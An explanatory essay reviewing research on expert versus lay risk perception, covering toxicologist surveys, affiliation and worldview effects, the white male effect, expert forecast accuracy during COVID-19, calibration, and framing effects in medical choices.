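Among the Canadian toxicologists, 32% agreed that they try hard to avoid contact with chemicals in their daily lives. Slovic and colleagues found this surprising and called for more research. In Britain the figure was 19%. In Portland, 40% of the public agreed with a stronger statement, that they did *everything they could* to avoid chemicals. Some toxicologists may be careful at home because they handle concentrated chemicals at work, but they weren't asked for their reasons.

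The researchers also looked at which attitudes went with high risk ratings. They averaged each person's hazard ratings into a single score and correlated it with agreement with each of 26 statements. Among toxicologists, for example, the score had a correlation of 0.44 with the belief that most chemicals cause cancer, and of −0.31 with the belief that people worry too much about getting cancer from chemicals. The researchers did the same for the public, and the two groups' lists of 26 correlations had a correlation of 0.84 with each other.

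This means that nearly the same attitudes distinguish worried people from relaxed ones among both toxicologists and laypeople, though the two groups can still hold different views. Among the Canadian toxicologists, 90% denied that most chemicals cause cancer, but the few who believed it tended to give higher ratings.

Toxicologists who rated one hazard highly also tended to rate others highly, even when the hazards were unrelated. Their ratings of nuclear power and street drugs, for instance, had a correlation of 0.32. No obvious fact about toxicology would make both more dangerous. Some people may be more inclined to worry, or readier to tick "high". Either way, part of the variation in experts' ratings has little to do with what they know about each hazard.

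### The Chemical B exercise

This can happen with general ratings because toxicologists aren't expected to know much about street crime. A stricter test is whether they agree when they read the same data in their own field. The Canadian and British surveys tested this with real results for bromoethane, an industrial chemical they called "Chemical B".

The data came from the US National Toxicology Program, which had run separate studies on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice. In each study, groups of about 50 animals breathed air containing 0, 100, 200 or 400 parts per million of the chemical, six hours a day and five days a week, for two years. The toxicologists read a summary and judged whether each study gave clear, some, equivocal, no or inadequate evidence that the chemical causes cancer. The researchers compared the toxicologists' answers with those of the programme's expert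 panel.

| Animals | One type of tumour found, at 0, 100, 200 and 400 ppm | Panel's judgment | Canadians who agreed | Britons who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male rats | Adrenal: 8 of 40, 23 of 45, 18 of 46, 21 of 46 | Some evidence | 35% | 47% |
| Female rats | Brain: 0 of 50, 1 of 50, 1 of 48, 3 of 50 | Equivocal | 27% | 32% |
| Male mice | Lung: 7 of 50, 6 of 50, 12 of 50, 15 of 50 | Equivocal | 26% | 28% |
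| Female mice | Uterus: 0 of 50, 4 of 50, 5 of 47, 27 of 48 | Clear evidence | 56% | 71% |

Only 5.7% of the Canadians and 2.6% of the British matched the panel on all four studies. Those figures exaggerate the disagreement, because few toxicologists would match all four even if most agreed with the panel on each one. If 60% had agreed on each study, and their answers had been unrelated, only 13% would have matched the panel every time. Agreement on each study is a fairer measure, and it was still low for every group except the female mice.

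The female mice were easy to judge, since more than half of those on the highest dose got tumours of the uterus and none of the unexposed mice did. The female rats were much harder. Three brain tumours among 50 animals could be a real effect or bad luck, depending on how common such tumours are in unexposed rats. The summary gave two figures from earlier experiments: 23 cases among 1,969 untreated rats, and 1 among 297 rats from inhalation chambers. Three or more tumours among 50 rats would occur by chance about 2% of the time at the first rate and less than 0.1% of the time at the second. The chamber rats lived in conditions closer to those of the exposed rats, but a rate based on a single tumour is unreliable. Toxicologists also have to remember that anyone who examines many organs will eventually find something unusual in one of them. There is no formula for weighing these points, and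 the Canadians' answers were spread across all five categories.

The exercise probably exaggerates how much toxicologists disagree in general. The researchers picked this chemical because its results were hard to interpret, the respondents saw only a summary, and only 27% of the Canadians frequently did risk assessments. The panel's answers were also judgments, so a toxicologist who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong. But regulators consult experts mainly about chemicals whose effects are unclear, and for those the answer may depend on which expert they ask.

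Toxicologists also had to extrapolate from mice to people. About 59% of the Canadians called Chemical B a probable or possible human carcinogen, yet 53% agreed that one part per billion in indoor air would be acceptable. These answers are compatible because one part per billion is 400,000 times less than the highest dose in the studies. If the 56% tumour rate in female mice at that highest dose fell in proportion to the dose, there would be between one and two cases per million. If there were a threshold, there would probably be none. This rough estimate ignores the differences between mice and people, but it shows how a toxicologist can think a chemical causes cancer without worrying about a trace of it.

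A second chemical in the survey, "Compound E", is a rubber preservative found in the teats of babies' bottles. About 69% of the Canadian toxicologists judged the risk of using it in rubber to be low or moderate, but 49% said its presence in the teats was unacceptable and only 25% said it was acceptable. They may have thought that babies were more vulnerable, or that a rubber preservative was not worth even a small risk to a baby. The second reason is a value judgment, like those laypeople make when they consider more than the number of deaths.

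### Does teaching the dose principle reduce worry?

Many people still fear chemicals. In 2019 Michael Siegrist and Angela Bearth published a survey of 5,631 people in eight European countries. Technology Networks' *Chemical-free World Wanted by Nearly 40% Of Europeans* reports that 30% said that chemicals scared them, and about 40% tried to avoid chemical substances and wanted to live in a world without them. Water and food consist of chemicals, so such a world would have neither. *Chemophobia* (Berezow, 2019), an article for an American advocacy group, adds that 82% did not know that table salt is the same substance whether it comes from the sea or a laboratory.

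SAIFood's *Are we all suffering from chemophobia?* concludes from the gap between fear and avoidance that Europeans are more frightened than they admit. The Canadian toxicologists give some reason to doubt this, because people can also avoid something as a simple precaution. A third of the toxicologists tried hard to avoid chemicals, but very few thought that most chemicals cause cancer.

Surveys had also found that people who know more toxicology fear chemicals less, but that doesn't show that knowledge reduces fear. Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist tested whether it does in an experiment on 448 Swiss adults (*Addressing Chemophobia*, 2020). Each person watched one of three videos, chosen at random and under three minutes long. One explained that natural and synthetic vitamin C are identical and that a chemical's toxicity depends on the dose. Another showed the benefits of chemicals in medicine,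 clothing and other products, to make people feel more positive about chemicals. The third was about black holes, for comparison.

People who watched the toxicology video averaged 2.57 on a fear scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.07 for the black-hole group. They also cared less about having natural ingredients in products, but they didn't feel more positive about the words "chemical substances". The group that watched the video about benefits did feel more positive, but its average fear score was 3.06, almost the same as the black-hole group's. So at least some lay worry seems to depend on beliefs that a short lesson can change.

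The effect may be smaller than it looks. Saleh and colleagues measured fear straight after the video and did not measure it again later, and the participants were 62 years old on average. Answers to some questions on the fear scale also depend on what people mean by "chemical". Someone who has just learned that a strawberry is made of chemicals will be less likely to want a world without them, but may be as worried as ever about pesticide on the strawberry. The toxicology group did better on questions about dose and about natural and synthetic substances. However, the video made no detectable difference to answers about what causes cancer, the subject on which the American public and the toxicologists had disagreed so strongly.

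## Do employer, worldview, gender and feeling sway scientists' risk judgments?

Toxicologists all learn the dose principle, so ignorance of it can't explain their disagreements. Their employers might explain some of them. An affiliation effect is a difference in risk judgment between experts in the same field who work for different kinds of employer, and the toxicologist surveys contain a well-known example.

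In the 1988 American survey, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic asked toxicologists whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans. Only 22% of those in industry agreed, compared with 48.9% in academia and 52.7% in government. When Slovic and colleagues asked the same question in Canada, the gap was smaller, with 42.1% agreeing in industry, 58.3% in academia and 56.4% in government. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so a 16-point gap between industry and academia would arise by chance more than one time in ten. But industry toxicologists were also the least likely to agree in Britain, and chance is unlikely to explain the same result in three countries.

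The Canadian and British toxicologists also judged the more general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

| Country and employer | Agreed with the general statement | Agreed with the statement about cancer | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | −26 |
| Canada, academia | 71.7% | 58.3% | −13 |
| Canada, government | 68.4% | 56.4% | −12 |
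| Britain, industry | 51.7% | 29.7% | −22 |
| Britain, academia | 36.9% | 39.3% | +2 |
| Britain, government | 50.0% | 35.2% | −15 |

In Canada, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, and in Britain they trusted them more. Their confidence dropped sharply only when the test had found cancer. Someone who thinks rats are poor models of people should doubt reassuring results as well as alarming ones, so the drop looks like resistance to findings that would cost an employer money.

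Experience rather than bias could also explain this. The huge doses in animal studies can produce misleading tumours, which is a reason to doubt positive cancer results in particular. Toxicologists in industry do more product testing than academics, so they may have seen more of these tumours. The British government toxicologists, whose employer doesn't sell the chemicals, also became less confident by 15 points when the statement mentioned cancer.

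Self-selection could also produce the gap. Suppose that 50 of 100 newly trained toxicologists trust animal cancer results and 50 doubt them. If 10 of the trusting ones and 20 of the doubters take jobs in industry, 33% of the industry group will trust the results, compared with 57% of everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow toxicologists from training into their jobs, which none of the three surveys did. Slovic and colleagues conclude that affiliation effects exist but that their surveys can't show what causes them.

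In the British hazard ratings, Slovic and colleagues found that academics were more likely than industry toxicologists to rate several hazards as moderate or high, by more than 15 percentage points. These included workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, but also alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has no obvious interest in whether sunbathing is dangerous, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the kind of person who works in each place. Gender explains a small part of the difference. Women gave higher ratings than men, and they made up 38% of the academics and 23% of the industry group. But even if women were 20 points more likely than men to rate a hazard as moderate or high, the extra women would add only about 3 points to the academics' figure.

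It may not matter much to a regulator whether toxicologists' jobs changed their views or their views led them to their jobs. Either way, a committee of industry toxicologists would probably take positive animal studies less seriously than a committee of academics would. The surveys don't show which committee would be right.

### Biologists and physicists on nuclear power

Scientists from different fields also disagree about the same hazard. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They saw more environmental risk overall, wanted stricter environmental management, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

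Differences in knowledge could account for some of this. A biologist may know more about what radiation does to a cell, and an engineer more about how likely it is to escape from a steel cask. If each gives extra weight to the part they understand, they will disagree even if neither is wrong about their own subject. But knowledge of cells doesn't explain the life scientists' stronger views about consent, which is a moral question. People with those views may be more likely to choose biology.

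Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists' employers mattered to their risk judgments independently of field. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Profit alone can't explain why federal scientists were less worried, but some of them were judging a technology that their own employer managed, because the federal government ran the nuclear weapons laboratories and was responsible for disposing of high-level waste.

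### Does worldview change the estimate or the advice?

A scientist's worldview could affect their estimate of how dangerous something is or their advice about how cautious to be. Only the effect on the estimate would be a bias, because deciding how cautious to be always requires values.

The Canadian toxicologists responded to eight statements about their worldviews, and Slovic and colleagues correlated the responses with each person's average rating of 38 hazards. Toxicologists gave higher ratings if they agreed that people in authority tend to abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) or that treating people more equally would mean fewer problems (0.20). They gave lower ratings if they thought it acceptable for society to impose very small risks on people without their consent (−0.20). The correlations for the other five statements, including one praising high technology, were too weak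 to distinguish from chance.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.25 means that distrust of authority shares about 6% of its variation with the risk ratings. If we picked two of these toxicologists at random, the one who distrusted authority more would have the higher average rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The influence might also run the other way, since a toxicologist who has seen companies hide dangerous results may come to distrust authority.

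The Chemical B exercise is closer to toxicologists' ordinary work than these general ratings are. Slovic and colleagues combined each Canadian's judgments of the four animal studies into one score and searched the rest of the survey for answers that predicted it. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women, to see high risks in Compound E and nuclear power, and to *disagree* that people in authority abuse their power. These four predictors accounted for about 16% of the variation in the score.

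Distrust of authority went with higher general ratings of risk but with seeing weaker evidence that Chemical B causes cancer. It is hard to think of a worldview that would explain both. The researchers searched 38 hazard ratings and about 30 opinion statements, and about three of these would pass the usual significance test by chance alone. In Britain, Slovic and colleagues found different predictors. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence had spent more years on experiments, worked more often with animals, and were readier to draw conclusions about humans from animal studies. Slovic and colleagues did not report a link with gender or any of the worldview statements.

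A general tendency to worry had a more consistent effect. Canadians who rated risks higher on average were less willing to accept one part per billion of Chemical B in indoor air, with a correlation of −0.24. The British correlation was −0.13. This tendency does seem to influence technical judgments, but it explains between 2% and 6% of the variation in this one.

#### Radiation standards

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, separated estimates from advice by asking for both. They surveyed two groups of scientists and engineers who were likely to disagree, all with master's degrees or doctorates. The groups were 872 people at four US Department of Energy national laboratories and 865 members of the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had long raised concerns about nuclear safety.

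Respondents considered three models of how low doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer: a threshold model, a linear (proportional) model, and a "supralinear" model, in which small doses do disproportionate harm. They chose the model they thought most likely to be correct, and then the one regulators should assume when setting safety standards.

About 70% of the laboratory scientists thought the threshold model was most likely to be correct, compared with 48% of the Union's members. This is a large difference on a question of fact, but it can't show that membership changed anyone's mind, because people join the Union partly because of their views on such matters. The threshold model, the least alarming of the three, was the most popular choice in both groups. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005 that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model. By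 that standard, the laboratory scientists were too relaxed about low doses, and so were many of the Union's members.

When asked about safety standards, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the Union's members chose a more cautious model than the one they thought was correct. Fewer than 1% chose a less cautious one. This caution is reasonable, just as it is reasonable for a parent who is fairly sure that a mushroom is edible to refuse to feed it to a child.

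Values helped to predict who made the more cautious choice. Among scientists who believed in the threshold model, those who would base standards on the supralinear one tended to be more egalitarian and to put the environment ahead of economic growth. They were also less willing to impose risks on people or leave technical decisions to experts. Whether they called themselves liberal or conservative made no detectable difference. All the variables together, including age and field, accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in how far respondents shifted. Barke and colleagues call the percentage "modest" in a later version, *Reconciling scientists' beliefs about radiation risks and social norms* (2007).

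This is good evidence that scientists' values influence their policy advice, but weak evidence that values distort their estimates. The statistical models were built to predict how far each scientist's recommended standard would depart from that scientist's own view of the facts. A minister who asks such a scientist "what limit should we set?" will get an answer that mixes biology with ethics. Asking separately what the dose does and what limit to set would at least let the minister tell the two apart.

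### Women, men and the "white male effect"

In most surveys of the public, women rate risks higher than men do. Several studies found this difference among scientists too, which suggests that the old explanation, that women know less science, is at best incomplete.

Among the British toxicologists, women were more likely than men to rate the risk as moderate or high for 27 of 29 hazards. The gap was widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors, but there was none for workplace chemical pollution, which is closer to a toxicologist's own subject. Men were also more likely to believe that carcinogens have a safe threshold. In Canada, Slovic and colleagues found the widest gaps for asbestos and breast implants. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found in 1997 that female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technologies than their male colleagues did, so the gap can't simply reflect a preference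 among women for biology over physics.

A survey of the American public suggests that biology doesn't explain the difference between men and women well either. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz compared white men, white women, and men and women of other races. White men rated risks lower than the other three groups, whose ratings were fairly similar. Researchers call this the white male effect. If being male lowered perceived risk by itself, men of other races should have given low ratings too.

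Most white men rated risks much as everyone else did. The difference came from the about 30% of them who gave extremely low ratings. These men were better educated, richer and more conservative than other respondents. They were also more inclined to trust government and industry to manage technology, and less inclined to give local residents a say over it. In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues traced this difference largely to white men with hierarchical and individualistic worldviews.

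People who build, manage and profit from technologies may see less danger in them because they have more control and get more of the benefit. Another explanation, from Kahan and colleagues, is that people play down a danger when admitting it would threaten their own group's standing. Either explanation would make the low ratings a product of social position. But this well-educated minority may simply have been right about some of the hazards, and a survey of opinions can't rule that out.

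The white male effect complicates every comparison between experts and the public, because the experts in these surveys were mostly well-educated men. About 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were male, and 71% had a doctorate or a medical degree. Some of the gap between toxicologists and the public may therefore come from differences in gender, education and income. Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* and found this problem in the more recent ones. A fair test would compare toxicologists with people in other professions, such as lawyers or accountants, of the same age, sex and income.

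Barke and colleagues found no detectable effect of gender on whether scientists chose a more cautious model for radiation safety standards. Both of their groups were mostly male, though, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

### Good chemicals and bad chemicals

About 91% of the British toxicologists agreed that rationality suffers when emotions influence scientific judgments. Slovic and colleagues later tested whether emotions influenced theirs.

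The test grew out of the finding that when laypeople rate a list of technologies, they tend to rate the ones they consider highly beneficial as safe. This is odd because risk and benefit often go together across real activities, since people have little reason to accept a dangerous technology that does nothing for them. Slovic's explanation is that people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the technology, or affect.

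Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson reported two experiments on this idea in 2000. In one, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse link between their ratings of risk and benefit than people who could take their time, as one would expect if feelings supply the fast answer. In the other, the researchers told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those told only that its benefits were high often lowered their rating of its risks. This result is harder to explain than the first without appealing to feelings, although participants might reasonably have guessed that more money had been spent on making a very useful technology safe.

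Members of the British Toxicology Society showed the same inverse link. Slovic and colleagues asked them to quickly rate 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand smoke, on a scale from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk from a very small exposure to each, defined as less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry.

This definition accounts for differences in toxicity. Benzene is more dangerous than aspirin gram for gram, so a regulator would start worrying about it at a much lower dose. A hundredth of the worrying dose should be nearly harmless for either chemical, and the toxicologists should have rated all the risks as low. Instead, the worse a toxicologist felt about a chemical, the riskier they tended to think the tiny exposure was. The correlation between favorable feeling and perceived risk was negative for 95 of the 97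 toxicologists, with a median of −0.50.

That result is much stronger than any of the worldview correlations, and it concerns a task within the toxicologists' own field. But it doesn't isolate the effect of emotion. The earlier British survey found that most toxicologists believe carcinogens that damage DNA have no safe threshold. Someone who holds that view could consistently think that a trace of benzene carries a little risk and a trace of aspirin carries none, and could dislike benzene for that reason. The feeling would then reflect the toxicologist's knowledge. The correlation also doesn't show how large the differences in rated risk were. A toxicologist who rated every exposure between "no risk" and "very slight risk" could have a correlation of −0.50 without being seriously wrong.

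Affect probably shifts toxicologists' ratings when they answer quickly and have little information to calculate with. The test did not measure whether this effect persists in a formal assessment, which takes months and involves several people.

### Responsibility for the risk

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) that experts perceive risks much as the public does, in both level and structure, except that experts responsible for managing a risk judge it to be drastically smaller than the public does.

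CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a summary from a European project on culture and disasters, describes a study that Sjöberg and Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg published in 1994. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon as high as the public did. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and no nuclear company produces it. If knowledge of radiation made people relaxed about it, the experts should have rated radon low as well.

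A later paper, *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste*, helps to show where the experts' confidence came from. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1997) asked Swedish nuclear experts, politicians and members of the public how long nuclear waste stays dangerous and how deep in bedrock it should be buried. The experts thought high-level waste, which is mostly used fuel, could injure people for about 20,000 years, while the average answer was about 2,000 years among the public and about 500 among politicians. Yet the experts wanted a shallower repository than the public did.

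The experts thought the material would stay dangerous for ten times as long as the public did, so they did not play down the material itself, but they had more faith in the plan for containing it. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg interpret the answers about depth as a measure of trust in the managers. That is plausible, but the supporting correlation is weak. Among politicians and the public, trust in waste experts correlated at only −0.16 with the depth people wanted for high-level waste. Many people don't know how 500 metres of rock affects escaping radiation, and may have picked a large number to be safe.

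Experts might have confidence in their own containment plan because they understand it, or because it is theirs. The people who manage a repository have usually also studied it, so separating these explanations requires experts who understand a technology but don't run it. The university scientists in Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey come close, and they saw more nuclear risk than scientists in federal organisations and private laboratories. That result supports Sjöberg, although the university scientists may have known less about how the waste programme worked.

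Sjöberg's claim that experts see risks at the same level as the public when they are not responsible for managing them is too broad. Canadian toxicologists rated nearly all the hazards lower than the public did, though they were not responsible for managing nuclear plants, crime or most of the others. Their education and gender may explain some of that gap. Sjöberg's proposal works better as a warning about experts who manage the hazards they judge than as a general account of expertise.

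### Judges outside and inside the courtroom

An experiment on American judges found that training can protect judgment from values, at least for the kind of decision the training covers. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), gave the same legal problems to 253 state judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students.

In one problem, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a border fence. The defendants' purpose should have made no difference to whether the containers counted as debris.

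Who the defendants were made a large difference to the public. Among people with a hierarchical and individualistic worldview, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. Among people with an egalitarian and communitarian worldview, who put more weight on collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%. The judges and lawyers mostly decided that neither group had broken the law, and their decisions did not follow their worldviews in this way. A second problem, about a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, gave a similar result. The law students fell between the public and the professionals, which suggests that legal training and experience made the difference. However, people who become judges may also differ from the public in other ways.

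Worldview divided the judges on the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana, just as it divided the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional training teaches people to notice the features of a case that matter for the decision, but protects them from the influence of worldview only within their profession. If so, a toxicologist's worldview should affect their ratings of crime more than their interpretation of a rat study. The British answers about Chemical B fit that prediction, since they were related to laboratory experience but not detectably to worldview.

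The experiment used only two imaginary cases, and it could detect a bias only if it made judges answer the versions of a case differently. If every judge were too lenient towards defendants, each version would get the same lenient answer, and the judges would look unbiased. This kind of experiment would also miss a bias shared by a whole profession, such as nuclear engineers or toxicologists. The judges also had nothing to gain from either verdict, whereas the experts Sjöberg was worried about were assessing risks they had to manage themselves. Courts don't rely on training to prevent bias from a personal stake, and a judge who has one is supposed to hand the case to someone else.

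## Are experts' risk estimates more accurate?

Employers, feelings and responsibilities may bias experts' judgments of risk, but laypeople have biases too, so experts' estimates could still be more accurate. Researchers have rarely checked both groups' estimates against what happened.

In 2001, Rowe and Wright reviewed nine comparisons of expert and lay risk judgments and found "little empirical evidence" that experts judge risk differently from the public or that experts are "more veridical", meaning closer to the truth.

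The first conclusion is surprising, because most of the nine studies reported large differences. In their 2009 chapter, Wright and colleagues describe two exceptions. Safety managers in the North Sea oil and gas industry saw its hazards much as the public did, and undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. Rowe and Wright object that gender and education could explain the gaps in the other studies. That is a good reason to doubt that expertise caused the differences, but not that they exist.

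The second conclusion reflects a lack of tests. Of the nine studies, only the thirty-hazard study had checked both groups against death rates, so the other eight could not have shown that experts were more accurate even if they were. "Little evidence that experts are better" is therefore a much weaker claim than "evidence that experts are no better". To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to test both groups on risks with known answers, use enough people to detect a difference, and find none.

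### Doctors, underwriters and a pandemic

At least one test of accuracy is not among the nine studies. In *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983) asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate than the students, but they still overestimated the risks, in a different pattern. Both groups gave higher estimates for diseases they had encountered more often. The researchers suggest that doctors and students may think about risk in similar ways but make different mistakes because they encounter different illnesses. A hospital doctor sees far more dying patients than a student does, but those patients are not typical of people with the disease.

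In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared university students with life underwriters, who decide whether to insure people's lives and on what terms. They asked both groups to estimate frequencies of death, to avoid the ambiguity of "risk".

Both groups judged how likely people are to die from various conditions, and how likely each condition is to kill someone who has it. The two probabilities can be very different. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but hardly anyone in Britain catches it. The chief underwriter said the second kind of estimate captured the essence of the job.

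When the researchers asked for these chances directly, both groups ranked the conditions roughly correctly but overestimated the chances, and the students did no worse than the underwriters. The researchers then presented the conditions in pairs and asked which killed more people, which was more lethal, and by how many times. The underwriters picked the right condition slightly more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. Their ratios were significantly more accurate than the students', though both groups underestimated the ratios. An example of this error would be thinking that one disease killed ten times as many people as another when it killed a hundred times as many.

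So the underwriters did have an advantage, but a small one for people who assess the risk of death for a living. They were better mainly at judging how much worse one risk is than another. Students were nearly as good at judging which risk is worse.

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) reports a larger test. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to make four predictions about the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The table gives each group's median answer. "Numerate" laypeople are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

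| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts' estimates were the most accurate on every question, and their advantage over the laypeople remained when the researchers accounted for age and gender, which answers part of Rowe and Wright's objection. The experts were more accurate because they predicted more deaths than the public did.

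The table somewhat overstates the experts' advantage, though. Only the number of deaths is a count. The other three outcomes depend on estimates of the fatality rate by epidemiologists at Imperial College London, and some of the experts probably knew earlier estimates of the same kind. On deaths, the experts' median was only 5,000 higher than that of the numerate laypeople, and both were far too low. The laypeople came this close to the experts partly because they thought the virus was much deadlier than it was but that far fewer people would catch it, and these two mistakes offset each other.

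The experts had a clearer advantage in knowing how uncertain they were. For each answer, everyone also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four outcomes. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the laypeople.

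Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they judge questions in their own fields. In mid-March 2020, 18 American experts in infectious disease modelling predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by 22 March, less than a week later. Their combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 7,061 and 24,180, but the actual number was 33,404. Recchia and colleagues also cite an analysis by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges from 27 studies, in which experienced professionals judged questions in their own fields. The professionals meant each range to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but in every study fewer than 90% of the ranges contained it.

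### Which tasks teach good judgment?

Experts in some fields are very well calibrated. In 1994 Bolger and Wright reviewed studies of expert judgment and found six in which the experts performed well and nine in which they performed poorly. Wright and colleagues attribute the difference to learnability and task fit. Learnability depends on data and feedback. Task fit depends on whether the question falls within the expert's experience and asks for the answer in a familiar form. The form alone can affect calibration. In one study, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

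American weather forecasters have plenty of data, state probabilities as part of their job, and soon find out whether it rained. Murphy and Brown found in 1985 that for some kinds of weather, these forecasters were more accurate than the statistical methods then available. Forecasters can also discover their own overconfidence quickly. If it rains on only 21 of the thirty days when a forecaster gave a 90% chance of rain, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly in only about one in 500 such sets of thirty forecasts. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out within minutes, are also well calibrated.

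Experience isn't enough to make people's estimates accurate if they don't pay attention to the results. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but Wagenaar and Keren found in 1986 that they were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur. Dealers have no reason to keep count, since their job is the same whatever the cards are.

People can also make their own feedback unreliable by acting on their predictions. In an example by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, a busy waiter gives worse service to customers he expects to tip badly. They then tip badly, and he feels vindicated. Clinical psychologists, whom Stuart Oskamp found to be poorly calibrated in 1965, face a similar problem. If a psychologist arranges extra care for a patient who seems likely to relapse, and the patient stays well, the prediction may have been wrong or the care may have worked.

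Underwriters get very little feedback on the accuracy of their judgments. Their trainers assess them by how closely they match senior underwriters, so a mistake that the seniors share can pass from one generation to the next. The outcome may come 20 years into a 25-year policy. Even then, one death is little evidence that the estimate was wrong, because some people with a 5% chance of dying do die.

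This explanation is plausible but a little too convenient. Wright and colleagues chose underwriting because it seemed to match the experts' skills well, and inferred that it was not truly learnable only after the underwriters had done little better than students. If researchers decide which tasks are learnable after seeing the results, the theory can explain any result. The details of how underwriters train support the theory better, because anyone could have checked them before the study.

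#### Why rare disasters teach so little

Experience gives experts little feedback on their estimates of rare disasters. Suppose one engineer thinks each dam of a certain type has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000. Over a 40-year career looking after one dam, each has about a 96% chance of seeing no failure if the first estimate is right and a 99.6% chance if the second is, so both will probably retire believing that experience has proved them right.

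Pooling the records of many dams helps, but slowly. With 100 such dams, it would take about 33 years without a failure before that record was 20 times as likely under the second engineer's estimate as under the first's. By then, engineers would probably have changed how they build and inspect dams, so the old record might no longer apply.

Engineers can calculate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of valves and other parts, which should help when they have good data on those parts. But when the inputs are judgments, dividing a problem into parts mainly makes the answers consistent with one another. In a 1988 experiment, Wright and colleagues asked people to forecast combinations of events directly and also to estimate the component probabilities. The researchers then combined those estimates, and the calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones.

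### The same risk in different words

Irrelevant changes in wording may influence experts even when they don't have to estimate anything. McNeil and colleagues tested this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) by asking 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reproduce two versions of the question. One describes survival. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year, and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The other version describes the same outcomes as cumulative deaths, with 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation.

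When the figures described survival, 18% of respondents chose radiation, and when they described deaths, 44% did. Those percentages combine the three groups, but Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. *Puzzle*, a Statistics.com article about the experiment, reports that the share of physicians who chose surgery fell from 84% to 50%, so the share who chose radiation rose from 16% to 50%. Surgery is more dangerous at first but saves more people in the long run. A doctor could reasonably prefer either treatment, but the preference should not depend on whether the same result is written as "90 live" or "10 die".

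Some of this effect may come from a misunderstanding. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students and found a large effect among students of medicine, students of statistics and others. But some participants complained that the 10, 32 and 66 deaths from surgery added up to 108 deaths among 100 patients. They hadn't realised that each figure included the earlier ones. The researchers then gave another group of students a version that said 10 would die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. The effect disappeared in this group. About 73% chose surgery when the figures described survival, and 71% when they described deaths.

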